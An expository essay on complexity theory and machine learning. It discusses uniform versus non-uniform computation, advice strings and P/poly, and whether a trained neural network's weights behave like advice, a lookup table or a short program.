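# Non-uniform computation, advice strings and lookup tables in trained neural networks

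## Programs, circuits and advice strings

Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, distinguishes uniform from non-uniform computation. A uniform computation uses one program of fixed length for inputs of every length. For example, the same few lines of code can sort ten names or ten million. A non-uniform computation has a separate circuit or program for each input length, and these need not resemble one another. *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), a post on the theory blog Computational Complexity, describes non-uniform computation as having been mostly a technicality that rarely helped in practice.

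Neural networks have renewed interest in the distinction between programs and circuits. A neural network's behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. The weights then stay fixed, and the network accepts inputs only up to some maximum length. It might be a general program that happens to run on bounded inputs, or it might be closer to a circuit built for one size. The difference matters because people often try to predict what training will produce by asking which solution is simplest, and a solution that is simple as a program can be large as a circuit.

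### One function, specified three ways

Some functions take n bits and return a single bit. Parity, for example, returns 1 when the input contains an odd number of 1s.

The crudest specification is a lookup table, which lists every input with its answer. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so for n = 20 the table has 1,048,576 rows. Parity follows a simple rule, but its table is as long as one filled with coin flips.

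Arora and Barak (2006), in *Circuits*, a draft chapter of their complexity textbook, define a Boolean circuit as a directed graph without cycles, in which wires lead from the n input bits through gates to an output. Each gate computes AND, OR or NOT of the bits that arrive at it. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The parity of two bits x and y takes four gates when written as (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y). Chaining 19 copies of that block gives the parity of 20 bits with 76 gates.

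The third specification is a program with a loop. It starts with 0, flips that value whenever the next bit is 1, and stops at the end of the input. The same few lines work for 20 bits or 20 million. A circuit without cycles cannot reuse its parts in this way, so it needs a separate copy of the loop's body for each repetition. Making those copies is called unrolling, and it makes the circuit grow with the number of repetitions, while the program stays the same length. Real chips contain cycles, which give them memory. Arora and Barak note that a chip of size C that finishes in T steps can be converted into a circuit without cycles whose size is proportional to C·T.

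Every function on n bits has a circuit of size on the order of n·2ⁿ, because a circuit can contain the function's whole table. Functions differ in whether they also have a small circuit.

### Circuit families and uniformity

A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so no single circuit computes parity for inputs of every length. Theorists therefore work with a circuit family, an infinite sequence C₁, C₂, C₃, … in which Cₙ handles inputs of n bits. Circuits for different lengths, such as C₂₀ and C₂₁, may use unrelated methods, and there may be no procedure that constructs Cₙ for every n.

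A uniformity condition requires that a single program, given n, can produce a description of Cₙ within a stated limit, commonly an amount of memory that grows only with the logarithm of n. Arora and Barak show that circuit families of polynomial size then solve exactly the problems that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time, the class called P. ("Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, as opposed to 2ⁿ.) Without the condition, polynomial-size families solve a larger class of problems, called P/poly.

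The larger class might be enough for someone who only meets inputs of bounded size. Satisfiability (SAT), the field's standard hard problem, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. In *Turing machines that take advice*, Lipton and Karp (1982) imagined that SAT has no efficient general algorithm, but that for every size ℓ a very short program handles all formulas of that size in about ℓ² steps. Arora and Barak picture a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that searches for one small circuit covering formulas of up to 100,000 variables. If it succeeded, manufacturers could put the circuit on a chip, and nobody would need to know how to build one for larger formulas.

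### Advice strings

P/poly can also be defined in terms of programs. It consists of the problems that polynomial-time programs can solve when they receive, alongside the input x, an advice string of polynomial length. The advice may depend on the length of x but not on x itself, so one string must serve all 2ⁿ inputs of length n. The advice can be anything, including something no algorithm could compute. The only limit is on its length. This limit matters because an advice string of 2ⁿ bits could be the whole lookup table.

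That the two definitions agree takes an argument in each direction, and University of Waterloo's *Non-Uniform Computation*, a set of lecture notes, gives both.

A single fixed program can simulate a circuit family if its advice for inputs of length n is a description of Cₙ. The program reads the description, computes the gates in order and returns the output. A polynomial-size circuit has a polynomially long description, and evaluating the circuit takes polynomial time.

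A program with advice can be turned into a circuit by unrolling its computation. Suppose the program runs on a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, which has a tape divided into squares and a head that reads and writes one square at a time. The first row of a grid records the full state of the tape at the start, and each later row records the state after one more step. If the machine takes t steps and uses s squares, the grid has t rows and s columns. Each cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours, so a circuit of constant size can compute it. Placing one such circuit at each cell gives a loop-free circuit of size proportional to s·t. The advice for length n is hardwired into the first row as constants, so only the input x varies.

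So an advice string and the wiring of a circuit are interchangeable ways of holding the same information. With either one, it is possible to decide some problems that no algorithm can. One example, given a numbering of all Turing machines, is the set of lengths n for which machine number n outputs 1 when its input is a string of n ones. Membership in this set is undecidable, like the halting problem, so no program gives the right answer for every n. One bit of advice per length is enough, however, because membership depends only on the length. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, give the corresponding circuits for any set of this kind. For a length in the set, the circuit is an AND of all the input bits, and for any other length, it always outputs 0.

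Each individual circuit is trivial. The difficulty is entirely in choosing the right circuit for each of infinitely many input lengths, and the definition of a family requires only that the right choices exist. Capping the input length therefore removes the difficulty. For lengths up to 1,000, the correct answers form a list of 1,000 bits, and an ordinary program can contain that list even if no one knows what the bits are.

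### A trick that works up to a size

Primality testing is a less artificial example, and people have actually computed advice for it. To test an odd number N, choose a smaller number a, called the base, and write N − 1 as 2ˢ·d with d odd. Compute the remainder of aᵈ on division by N, then square it repeatedly, up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder each time. N passes if the first remainder is 1 or any remainder in the sequence is N − 1. Every odd prime passes, but so do some composite numbers. The smallest that passes for base 2 is 2047, which is 23 × 89. Here d is 1023, a multiple of 11. Since 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves remainder 1 on division by 2047, 2¹⁰²³ does too.

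Rabin proved that a composite passes for at most a quarter of the bases, as *Strengthening the Baillie-PSW primality test* (2020) recounts. The Miller–Rabin test therefore draws bases at random, and a composite passes k independent draws with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ.

The non-uniform version replaces the random draws with a fixed list of bases. Jiang and Deng (2012), in *Strong pseudoprimes to the first 9 prime bases*, list the smallest composite that passes the test when the bases are the first few primes, and extend the list of these values to the first eleven primes. Sorenson and Webster (2015), in *Strong Pseudoprimes to Twelve Prime Bases*, add the values for twelve and thirteen. The test makes no mistakes on numbers below the value in the middle column.

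| Bases | Smallest composite that passes for all of them | Exact for all odd numbers of up to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,047 | 10 bits |
| 2, 3 | 1,373,653 | 20 bits |
| 2, 3, 5 | 25,326,001 | 24 bits |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 3,215,031,751 | 31 bits |
| first 9 primes (2 to 23) | 3,825,123,056,546,413,051 | 61 bits |
| first 12 primes (2 to 37) | 318,665,857,834,031,151,167,461 | 78 bits |
| first 13 primes (2 to 41) | 3,317,044,064,679,887,385,961,981 | 81 bits |

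The twelve bases 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29, 31 and 37 thus decide primality for every number that fits in a 64-bit computer word, and for some larger numbers. (The bases are prime and need no test.) The list is advice in the exact sense because it is the same for all numbers of a given length and stops being sufficient at greater lengths. Certifying such a list takes far more computation than using it. Jiang and Deng ran their search for about 105 hours on a desktop computer, after which any number below their bound needs only nine quick tests.

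A rule of this sort can also include a small table. *Solving Diophantine Equations* (2016) notes that the bases 2, 3, 5 and 7 give the right answer for every number up to 2.5·10¹⁰ except 3,215,031,751. Storing that one exception extends the four-base list from 31-bit numbers to 34-bit numbers. The result could be called an algorithm or a partly memorised list of answers, and the choice is mostly a matter of taste.

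Good lists exist at every length, by a counting argument. If n bases are drawn at random from a range wide enough that their remainders are close to evenly spread, a given n-bit composite passes the test for all of them with probability roughly 4⁻ⁿ. There are fewer than 2ⁿ such composites, so the probability that any of them passes for every base is at most about 2⁻ⁿ. This is less than 1, so at least one list includes a failing base for every n-bit composite. By the same reasoning, every problem that an efficient randomised algorithm solves with a small error rate is in P/poly.

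Primality has uniform solutions too. In 2004 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a single algorithm that is exact for inputs of every length. And if the extended Riemann hypothesis holds, the first m primes are enough for every number below e^√(m/2), a bound that Sorenson and Webster cite. At the size where thirteen primes actually suffice, this bound would require about 6,400. The list of thirteen is short in large part because it relies on facts about one range of numbers that do not extend beyond it.

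### Program length and the universal prior

The usual measure of simplicity for programs is the length in bits of the shortest one that outputs a given string or computes a given function. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a string this way. Parity has a very short program. A table of 2²⁰ coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the table itself. No program decides the undecidable set of lengths, but one of little more than 1,000 bits can decide membership for the first thousand lengths.

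"Shortest" depends on the programming language. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, an essay on how neural networks generalise, states the standard bound on how much. Write C(f, A) for the length of the shortest program for f on machine A, and C(A, B) for the length of a program that makes machine B simulate machine A. Then

C(f, B) ≤ C(f, A) + C(A, B).

A program written in language A can run in language B with an interpreter for A in front of it. The second term, the length of that interpreter, does not depend on f, so the choice of language matters proportionally less as functions grow more complex.

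The bound is less reassuring for a single function. One can always invent a language that has a one-symbol command for that function, which makes its program length almost zero. The bound still holds because the interpreter for that language must contain the function. Bushnaq regards the constant as typically small for the machines people would normally use, which seems fair. Even so, a difference of a few dozen bits between two functions may reflect the choice of language, while a difference of a million bits probably reflects the functions themselves.

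Ray Solomonoff based a rule for prediction on program length. Before any data arrive, the rule assigns each program a weight that halves with every additional bit of length. A hypothesis's weight under this universal prior is the sum of the weights of all the programs that express it, and the shortest of them tends to dominate. A hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits longer than a rival's starts with roughly a thousandth of the rival's weight. As data arrive, the predictor shifts weight towards programs that predicted them well. If some program of length L bits generates the data, the total excess error over all future predictions is at most L bits, however much data there is.

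A preference for short programs can arise even when all programs are weighted equally. Suppose that every program is T bits long, and that a program which needs only k bits ignores the rest. The unused bits can take any of 2ᵀ⁻ᵏ values, so 2ᵀ⁻ᵏ of the 2ᵀ programs behave identically and together hold a share of 2⁻ᵏ, which is larger for simpler hypotheses. Bushnaq builds a version of Solomonoff's predictor in this way, and *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* uses the same observation to compare program space with the space of a network's weights.

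Solomonoff's full rule is uncomputable, and it ignores running time. A ten-line program that loops a billion times has the same prior weight as a ten-line program that finishes at once, though the first might be hundreds of millions of times larger when unrolled into a circuit. Capping time and memory, as Bushnaq does, makes the predictor computable, but the guarantee then covers only programs that fit within the caps.

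### A trained network is one finite circuit

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) through a fixed stack of layers. After training, the weights are constants, which can be hardwired into a circuit just as advice can. The context window, the largest number of tokens the model accepts at once, limits the number of input wires, and shorter texts can be padded to full length. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so multiplying two 16-bit numbers is a function from 32 bits to 16, which a finite circuit can compute. Replacing every arithmetic operation in every layer with such a circuit and connecting them produces a single loop-free circuit.

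The circuit is wide and shallow. Fortnow puts the largest models of early 2026 at a window of about a million tokens and a depth of about a hundred layers. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task*, a longer window makes the circuit wider but not deeper; depth increases only when the model produces a token and feeds it back as input. Models do this when they write out reasoning before an answer, but the computation is still a finite circuit. With a budget of T tokens, it unrolls into at most T copies of the original circuit in sequence, plus extra input wires for the random bits used to choose tokens.

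To connect such an object with complexity theory, we let the window grow and ask which class the resulting circuits belong to. The usual answer is TC0, the class of circuit families with constant depth and polynomial size whose gates may take any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1. Because majority gates make counting easy, parity, which took a long chain of small gates above, needs only a few layers. For each odd number k, the circuit checks in parallel whether the input has at least k ones but not k + 1, then takes the OR of the results.

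*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a non-uniform TC0 family can simulate any transformer whose internal numbers have on the order of log n bits of precision. Part of the proof uses a lookup table, since a function of c·log n bits has only nᶜ possible inputs and a circuit can store all its answers while remaining polynomial in size. The circuit's depth grows with the number of layers, not with n. The paper also proves a uniform version, which makes sense because a transformer that uses the same weights for all input lengths is already close to a single program. The model becomes non-uniform when its weights change with the length. Strobl and colleagues treat that as a stronger assumption because it would mean learning a different transformer for each maximum length.

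These ideas are hard to apply to one particular model because uniformity is a property of infinite families, and a trained network is only one member. Strobl and colleagues write that fixing a maximum length "makes all languages finite, collapsing many language classes into one". Fortnow argues that weights are best seen as non-uniform advice, but he also warns that non-uniformity and running time must be discussed with care at a fixed length. When a reader of Computational Complexity objected that depth is hardly constant because new models keep adding layers, the reply conceded that asymptotic theory is hard to match with real systems.

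The theory is still worth keeping because context windows are growing, from 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo in 2023 to around a million, and because some of its predictions also hold for very short inputs. Strobl and colleagues connect theoretical reasons to doubt that transformers can recognise parity with experiments in which transformers failed to learn it on strings of 2 to 50 bits. The connection is suggestive rather than exact, since they also list a special construction that does compute parity.

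One can look for the shortest program, or the smallest circuit, that reproduces what a given network does. Researchers disagree about whether these measures of simplicity help predict which network training will find. If the weights are an advice string, they may hold a lot of information that is useful for one range of inputs but would not appear in any short general program, like the list of twelve primes. Some researchers argue that training favours functions with short programs anyway, even though it produces a finite circuit. Others reply that training only adjusts numbers inside a circuit whose wiring and size are fixed, so neither program length nor gate count describes what it selects.

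## The view that trained weights are an advice string

An advice string is a natural model for work done once to make many later computations quick. Training a neural network fits this pattern. A company spends months adjusting a model's weights, freezes them, and then uses them to answer millions of unrelated questions. Like advice, the frozen weights do not depend on the question. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow drew the comparison on the blog Computational Complexity in October 2025 and developed it in a paper the following year.

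### Slow training, fast use

Fortnow defends the comparison on grounds of running time, data and capabilities.

A trained model responds within seconds, or within minutes if it writes out its reasoning, while training takes months and covers hundreds of trillions of tokens. By a common rule of thumb, a token takes about three times as much computation in training as in use. Training on 200 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly as much computation as reading 600 million full context windows of a million tokens each, which is far too much to repeat for every question.

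The weights also depend on the training data, and Fortnow describes them as a lossy compression of it. A trillion 16-bit weights occupy 2 terabytes, while 200 trillion tokens of training data, at three to four bytes per token, occupy 600 to 800 terabytes.

Fortnow admits that the argument from capabilities is harder to express mathematically. Models trained on more data also reason better and make fewer things up. He concludes that new weights amount to an algorithm that computes in a different way.

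P/poly requires exact yes-or-no answers, but language models make mistakes. Fortnow therefore treats a model as a probability distribution over texts, one that a polynomial-size circuit can compute. He adds that a shallow network can get past its fixed depth by running code, as well as by writing out its reasoning.

Theorists have proven few limits on what advice could do, even in a shallow circuit. When Fortnow wrote his post, nobody had proved that non-uniform TC0 circuits can't solve every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Theorists would be astonished if these circuits could solve them all.

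Advice must also be of polynomial length. Fortnow compares about a trillion weights with a context of about a million tokens, and places the number of weights "somewhere between a square and a cube of the input length". His round figures give exactly the square, since (10⁶)² = 10¹². Measured in bits, the weights take up about 1.6 × 10¹³ and the context about 2.8 × 10⁷, so the size of the weights is roughly the input length raised to the power 1.8. By either measure, the weights are far smaller than a lookup table for the same context, which would need more than 2^1,000,000 rows.

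A single pair of numbers cannot establish polynomial growth, however, because any number is some power of a million. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and a window of 2,048 tokens, so its number of weights was about the 3.4th power of its window length. The model in Fortnow's comparison has a window almost 500 times as long and about six times as many weights. The number of weights does not seem to follow any formula in the window length. Companies choose it largely according to their budgets and data.

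### How weights can hold advice

The formal case began with recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs, so they can process texts of any length with a fixed number of units. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a recurrent network's power depends on what kind of numbers its weights are. *Computational Power of Neural Networks* (Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann, 1997) summarises the results. With integer weights, the network can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. With fractions, it matches a Turing machine. With arbitrary real numbers, it solves exactly the problems in P/poly in polynomial time.

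A real number has infinitely many digits, and the proof uses them as storage. The encoding uses the digit 3 for each 1 and the digit 1 for each 0, and treats the result as a fraction in base four. The bits 1, 0, 1 become 0.313, which is 55/64. Each unit in the network computes a weighted sum and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. If q is the stored number, clipping 4q − 2 gives the first bit. In this example, 4q − 2 is about 1.44, which clips to 1. Subtracting the digit 3 from 4q leaves 7/16, or 0.13 in base four, and the same procedure then reads the next bit. Because the encoding never uses the digits 0 and 2, there are gaps between the possible values, and these gaps allow a clipped sum to distinguish a stored 0 from a stored 1.

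One weight can therefore hold the advice strings for every input length, one after another. But over T steps, only the first c·T binary digits of each weight affect the result, where c is a constant. A polynomial-time computation thus uses only polynomially many digits, which is the amount of advice that P/poly allows.

Balcázar and his co-authors then classified the networks by how much information those digits contain. Suppose that an efficient program can reconstruct the first n digits of each weight from f(n) bits. If a fixed program can produce the digits with no further information, the network solves only problems in P. If the program needs on the order of log n bits, the network solves the problems that ordinary programs solve with that much advice. With no limit on f, the class is P/poly. There are infinitely many levels between P and P/poly, each strictly more powerful than the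 one below. Cabessa and Strozecki (2023), in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, obtain a similar hierarchy for networks whose weights change during the computation. In all these networks, the extra power over an ordinary program comes from information in the weights.

Physical networks have weights of finite precision, but the digits of those weights still matter. He and Papakonstantinou (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks*, study ReLU networks, whose units output a weighted sum of their inputs, or 0 if the sum is negative. Any function on 20 bits has a table of 1,048,576 answers, which fits into 1,024 weights of 1,024 binary digits each. The first ten input bits select a weight and the last ten select a digit. For n input bits, this takes on the order of 2^(n/2) units, far fewer than the gates that most functions require. The saving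 disappears if we count the bits in the weights as part of the network's size. A fair measure of a model's advice is therefore the number of weights times the bits per weight, or 16 trillion bits in the example above.

### Transformers with and without advice

The uniform TC0 limit on transformers applies when the same weights are used for inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal prove this limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, then consider a transformer that receives advice in its input. The advice is a circuit written as text, which gives each gate's threshold and pointers to the gates that feed it, and it is supplied together with the question. A transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any such circuit of depth d, using two layers for each level. In each pair, the first layer fetches the values that the pointers refer to, and the second counts the 1s and compares the count with the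 threshold.

If the text describing the circuit depends only on the length of the question, it is an advice string. Transformers with such advice can solve every problem in non-uniform TC0, including some undecidable ones. In this construction, though, the weights are the general program, and the advice is more like the fixed instructions that a company places before every user's question.

The weights can hold the advice only if they are allowed to vary with the input length. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) allow a separate transformer for each length. They store a circuit in its position embeddings, the learned numbers that mark where each token stands in the text. The transformer then computes one gate of the circuit per reasoning step.

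For example, a transformer can compute the circuit x₂ AND (NOT x₁) with the two inputs at positions 1 and 2. The embedding at position 2 specifies that the next gate is NOT, applied to position 1, so the transformer writes NOT x₁ at position 3. The embedding at position 3 specifies that the next gate is AND, applied to positions 2 and 3, so the transformer writes the answer at position 4. The attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions, fetches each gate's inputs. A circuit with T gates takes about T steps, however deep it is. With polynomially many steps, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P/poly.

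Each of the three proofs of P/poly power has a counterpart in which an efficient algorithm must produce the weights, and this requirement shrinks the class to P. The same contrast holds between smaller complexity classes for a single pass through a transformer. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) prove the uniform result in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* for transformers given extra filler tokens as working space, and Li and colleagues prove the non-uniform result.

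| Network | Class if an efficient algorithm produces the weights | Class if the weights can be anything |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, polynomial running time | P | P/poly |
| ReLU network, polynomial size including weight bits | P | P/poly |
| Transformer, polynomially many reasoning steps | P | P/poly |
| Transformer, single pass, precision growing with log n | uniform TC0 | non-uniform TC0 |

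The form of the uniformity condition can matter little. Svete and colleagues compare fully uniform families, in which one set of weights serves every input length, with families in which a program with logarithmic memory generates a separate set for each length. They find that both kinds of family solve the same class of problems if precision grows with the input length n and the transformer repeats a block of layers at least on the order of log n times. Families of transformers can solve undecidable problems only when no algorithm has to produce the weights.

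### Training data as restricted advice

Training has to find weights from examples and cannot simply pick the best of all possible weights. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2020) defines a complexity class, BPP/samp, for computation with examples. BPP contains the problems that efficient randomised algorithms solve with an error probability of at most 1/3. In BPP/samp, the algorithm also receives polynomially many examples with correct answers. An efficient procedure samples these examples from inputs of the relevant length. The algorithm must then answer every input of that length correctly with probability at least 2/3.

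Examples can let an algorithm solve problems that no algorithm can solve without them. If the right answer depends only on the length of the input, as with the undecidable set of lengths described earlier, a single example gives the answer for all inputs of its length. BPP/samp is therefore strictly larger than BPP. It also lies within P/poly, by the counting argument that showed good lists of primality bases exist, with a fixed collection of examples and random choices as the advice.

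In a more practical case, Huang and colleagues encode p numbers in a quantum system, let the system evolve and measure it. An ordinary computer cannot efficiently predict the average measurement in general, unless quantum computers have no advantage over ordinary ones. But the average is a quadratic function of the p numbers, with p² coefficients, and a learner can fit those coefficients to measured examples. It needs on the order of p²/ε² examples for an average error of ε. The ordinary computer can then make predictions without simulating the quantum system, because the examples supply the coefficients that would be hard to compute. This gives Fortnow's argument from data a precise form. *Quantum machine learning advantages beyond hardness of evaluation* (2025) defines a version of BPP/samp for such cases, in which a quantum computer supplies the examples.

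Examples are nevertheless weaker than advice. *On classical advice, sampling advice and complexity assumptions for learning separations* (2024) proves that BPP/samp is strictly smaller than P/poly. For example, suppose that for each length n, the right answer is 1 for one randomly chosen n-bit string and 0 for all others. Then n bits of advice are enough to specify the string, but a polynomial number of examples will almost certainly all have the answer 0, so they don't reveal it.

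Even when the data determine good weights, finding them may be infeasible. In an example adapted from Fortnow, each training text consists of a message encrypted with the same key, followed by the original message. A model whose weights contained the key could predict the original from the encrypted version. If the cipher is secure, no efficient training procedure can find such weights. P/poly still includes such models, because its definition requires only that good advice exists.

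### One network is not a family

A single trained model is one finite function, so it belongs to P as well as to P/poly, and calling its weights P/poly advice does not distinguish it from an ordinary program. The same objection weakens the theorems about what transformers cannot do. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* notes that its limits apply only to large enough inputs, and that transformers may easily solve the same problems at small sizes.

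Successive models with longer windows are hard to treat as a family, because advice may change only with the length of the input. A company can release two models with the same window, and the newer one may give a better answer to the same twenty-word question. A commenter on Computational Complexity argued that GPT-4 behaves drastically differently from GPT-3, whereas a larger multiplication circuit only multiplies longer numbers. Fortnow's argument from capabilities relies on newer models giving better answers to the same inputs, so it is the hardest of his three arguments to fit into the technical definition.

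Another commenter suggested data structures as a better comparison. A data structure is information that a program organises once, like the index of a library, so that it can answer later queries quickly. It depends on a particular body of data, and the length of the query has no special role. This seems a more accurate description of trained weights, and it preserves Fortnow's practical point that a lot of computation in advance reduces the computation needed later.

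An advice string can formally serve more than one input size, which answers a third complaint in the comments, that nothing in the weights appears specific to one size. Balcázar and colleagues require the advice for length n to work for all shorter inputs too. Joining the separate strings for lengths 1 to n makes the advice at most about n times as long, so its length is still polynomial.

For a real model, a factor of n is large. If a trillion weights were divided into separate advice for a million lengths, each length would get a million weights on average, enough for only a very small transformer. A capable model therefore has to reuse most of its weights across many lengths. This reuse does not make it a general program. The list of twelve primes also works for every length up to 78 bits, but it fails on some longer numbers.

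A better test is how a model performs on inputs longer than those in its training data. Theorists usually let a transformer accept inputs of any length, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares it in this respect to a finite automaton. But some designs cannot process longer inputs at all. Li and colleagues point out that a model that learns a separate embedding for each position cannot learn one for a position that never occurs in training. If the model relies on those embeddings, its solution is specific to a range of lengths, which is close to non-uniformity in the technical sense.

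### Training is also an algorithm

The strongest objection to the technical label is that a single machine could generate the weights for every network in a family. A commenter on Computational Complexity described one that, given n, sets up a transformer of a suitable size and trains it by gradient descent, using a polynomial amount of computation. A family with such a generator is uniform by definition. Fortnow concedes that the learning process is "typically uniform".

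How much this matters depends on how long the algorithm that generates the weights may run. Balcázar and colleagues show that if some algorithm can compute the weights, however slowly, recurrent networks running for polynomial time solve exactly the decidable problems in P/poly, which is still more than P. Marshall, Gyurik and Dunjko (2024), in *On Bounded Advice Classes*, study the same question with generators of limited power and name machine learning as an application. Advice provably helps when the generator may run for exponential time, but it adds nothing to P when the generator is limited to polynomial time, because the program that uses the advice could generate it first. For some generators in between, such as polynomial-time machines that can call a SAT solver, whether the advice helps depends on open problems in complexity theory.

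Training seems to take polynomial time. Fortnow says it would be a stretch to call its running time exponential in the length of the input. On the rough figures above, training takes 600 million times as much computation as reading one window, and 600 million is about a million to the power of 1.5. If this pattern held as models grew, and a program could also generate the data, the training run and the finished model would together count as one efficient program.

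This objection does not refute the practical claim about running time, because complexity theory ignores factors of that size. A program that retrained its model before every answer would still run in polynomial time, but it would be too slow to be practical.

The objection can also be stated in terms of information. Anyone with the training code, the data and the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training, could in principle repeat the run and obtain the same weights. The weights therefore contain no more information than the code, data and seed together. For some networks, this limit is low. Li and colleagues tested their theory on small transformers, using examples that a program generated during training. However many weights those transformers have, a modest amount of code and a seed are enough to reproduce them, so describing the weights as a large body of advice would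 be misleading.

For language models, the limit is too loose to be useful. The data in the example above occupy at least 600 terabytes and the weights only 2, so the weights themselves are a far shorter description than one that lists the data. No one knows a short program that generates the data, which record what people have observed, measured and worked out over a long time. A family of such models would fit BPP/samp better than P/poly, since its weights would hold what an efficient procedure extracted from examples it could not have generated itself. The fit is still imperfect, because BPP/samp requires a reliable answer to every input and language models do not guarantee one.

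Where a short description of the weights exists, using it means running the training again. A few pages of code and a seed may specify a network completely and still be too slow to replace it when someone wants an answer in seconds. The shortest program that runs as fast as the network might not be much shorter than the weights.

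## The view that training still favours short programs

A finished network can be one finite circuit even if training strongly favours functions with short programs. People who hold this view accept that the weights have a fixed size and handle a limited range of inputs, but they think much of the weights' capacity is redundant. They argue that training on regular data tends to produce weights that behave like a short program, and that this explains why networks do well on inputs that were not in the training data.

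*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the view. Furman hypothesises that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, ends up with the kind of solution that a search for the simplest program would find. He says the hypothesis still needs a formal theory. He describes the view as common among researchers at the leading AI companies but rarely written down. At the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, Sam Altman asked why unsupervised learning works. His colleague Dan Selsam answered "Compression" and went on to call Solomonoff induction the ideal intelligence.

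### A chip with many configurations

All networks of a given design have the same number of weights, so it isn't obvious how one could be simpler than another. Furman compares a network to a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of generic logic components that an engineer configures after manufacture. Every configuration has the same length in bits, but one may specify a small adder and leave most of the grid idle, while another specifies a circuit that needs every component.

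Networks also have parts that don't affect their output. A dead neuron, for instance, outputs 0 for every input, so the network computes the same function as a smaller network without it. Furman calls what is left after such reductions the effective program. Many settings of the weights can give the same effective program, and different effective programs can compute the same function.

Furman's evidence includes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained an image classifier on real labels and then trained the same design on random ones. The network fitted both sets almost perfectly but did well on new images only after training on the real labels. Network size can't explain the difference, because it was the same both times. Furman's explanation is that a short program fits the real labels but not the random ones, so training on the random labels had to fall back on something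 like a lookup table.

He also argues from the size of networks. The standard proof that networks can approximate any continuous function uses what is in effect a lookup table for continuous inputs, and the number of neurons this requires grows exponentially with the number of inputs. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about a million inputs. Practical networks are far too small for this construction, so the functions they learn must have some structure that lets fewer neurons compute them.

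These arguments are evidence against lookup tables, but they don't show that training favours short programs in particular. Furman defines a program as a composition of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs, so a circuit counts as a program even though it has no loops. When a reader pointed out that a Boolean circuit is not a universal model of computation, Furman agreed that the correct notion is a uniform family of circuits. But the networks in his examples are single circuits, and nobody has shown that they belong to such a family.

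For a fixed input length, a function with a small circuit also has a fairly short program, because a circuit with s gates can be described in about s·log s bits. But a short program that runs for a long time need not have a small equivalent circuit, and much of the case against the view depends on this.

Another objection is that most trained networks look like a mess inside. Furman replies that neuroscientists who probed the transistors of an old games processor would also find a mess, even though the processor runs programs. This reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because failing to find a program no longer counts for much against it.

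### The same function from a table or a rule

One of Furman's main examples is a small transformer that learns to add two numbers and find the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. It first memorises its training examples and much later switches to a method based on trigonometry. A commenter objected that a lookup table and a trigonometric method generalise identically if they compute the same function. On this view, training favours simple functions, regardless of the mechanism that computes them.

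The objection is correct for a complete table. A table that covers all 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers gives the right answer every time, as the trigonometric method does. But the memorising network had stored only its training examples, perhaps 30% of the pairs, so it computed a different function.

Furman answered that a function is simple only in the sense that a short program for it exists. Gradient descent has no access to that program unless the network already contains something close to it. Two networks can give the same answers, and therefore have the same error, yet respond differently to further training because their weights differ.

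This is a good reply about training, but it weakens the link to Solomonoff. Program length is a property of the function a network computes, whatever mechanism the network uses. A network that stores the complete table for addition modulo 113 therefore has the same low program length as one that uses the trigonometric method. Even a proof that training favours functions with short programs would leave open whether the weights contain a rule or a table.

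The commenter then suggested a version of the hypothesis that avoids the problem of mechanism. In this version, a function's weight is the probability that a network with random parameters computes it. Furman thought there was a good chance that this was "like 80% of the story".

### From counting programs to measuring weights

Bushnaq works out the mathematics of that version. He starts from the padding argument that more programs of a given length compute a simple function than a complex one, because the bits after the end of a short program can be anything.

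Let M be the universal machine with his caps on time and memory. The predictor sees an input, gives a probability for its label (0 or 1), learns the true label and shifts weight towards the programs that predicted well. Its error on each label is the number of bits of surprise, so a label to which it gave probability 1/4 costs 2 bits. Let μ be the process that produces the labels, and let μ* be any program that fits within the caps. Write H(μ, q) for the expected error of a predictor q on one label. Then, over N labels,

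Σ H(μ, M) ≤ C(μ*, M) + Σ H(μ, μ*).

The predictor's total error is at most the total error of μ* plus the length of μ* in bits. Suppose μ* is 5,000 bits long and has an average error of 0.1 bits per label. Over a million labels, its total error is 100,000 bits, so the predictor's is at most 105,000 bits, an average of 0.105 bits per label. The program μ* only has to run within the caps and approximate the true process reasonably well.

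The bound makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. If the first half of the images show animals outdoors and the second half show them indoors, the excess is still at most 5,000 bits. All of it could fall on the indoor images, though, so good predictions on the outdoor images do not guarantee good predictions when the indoor ones begin.

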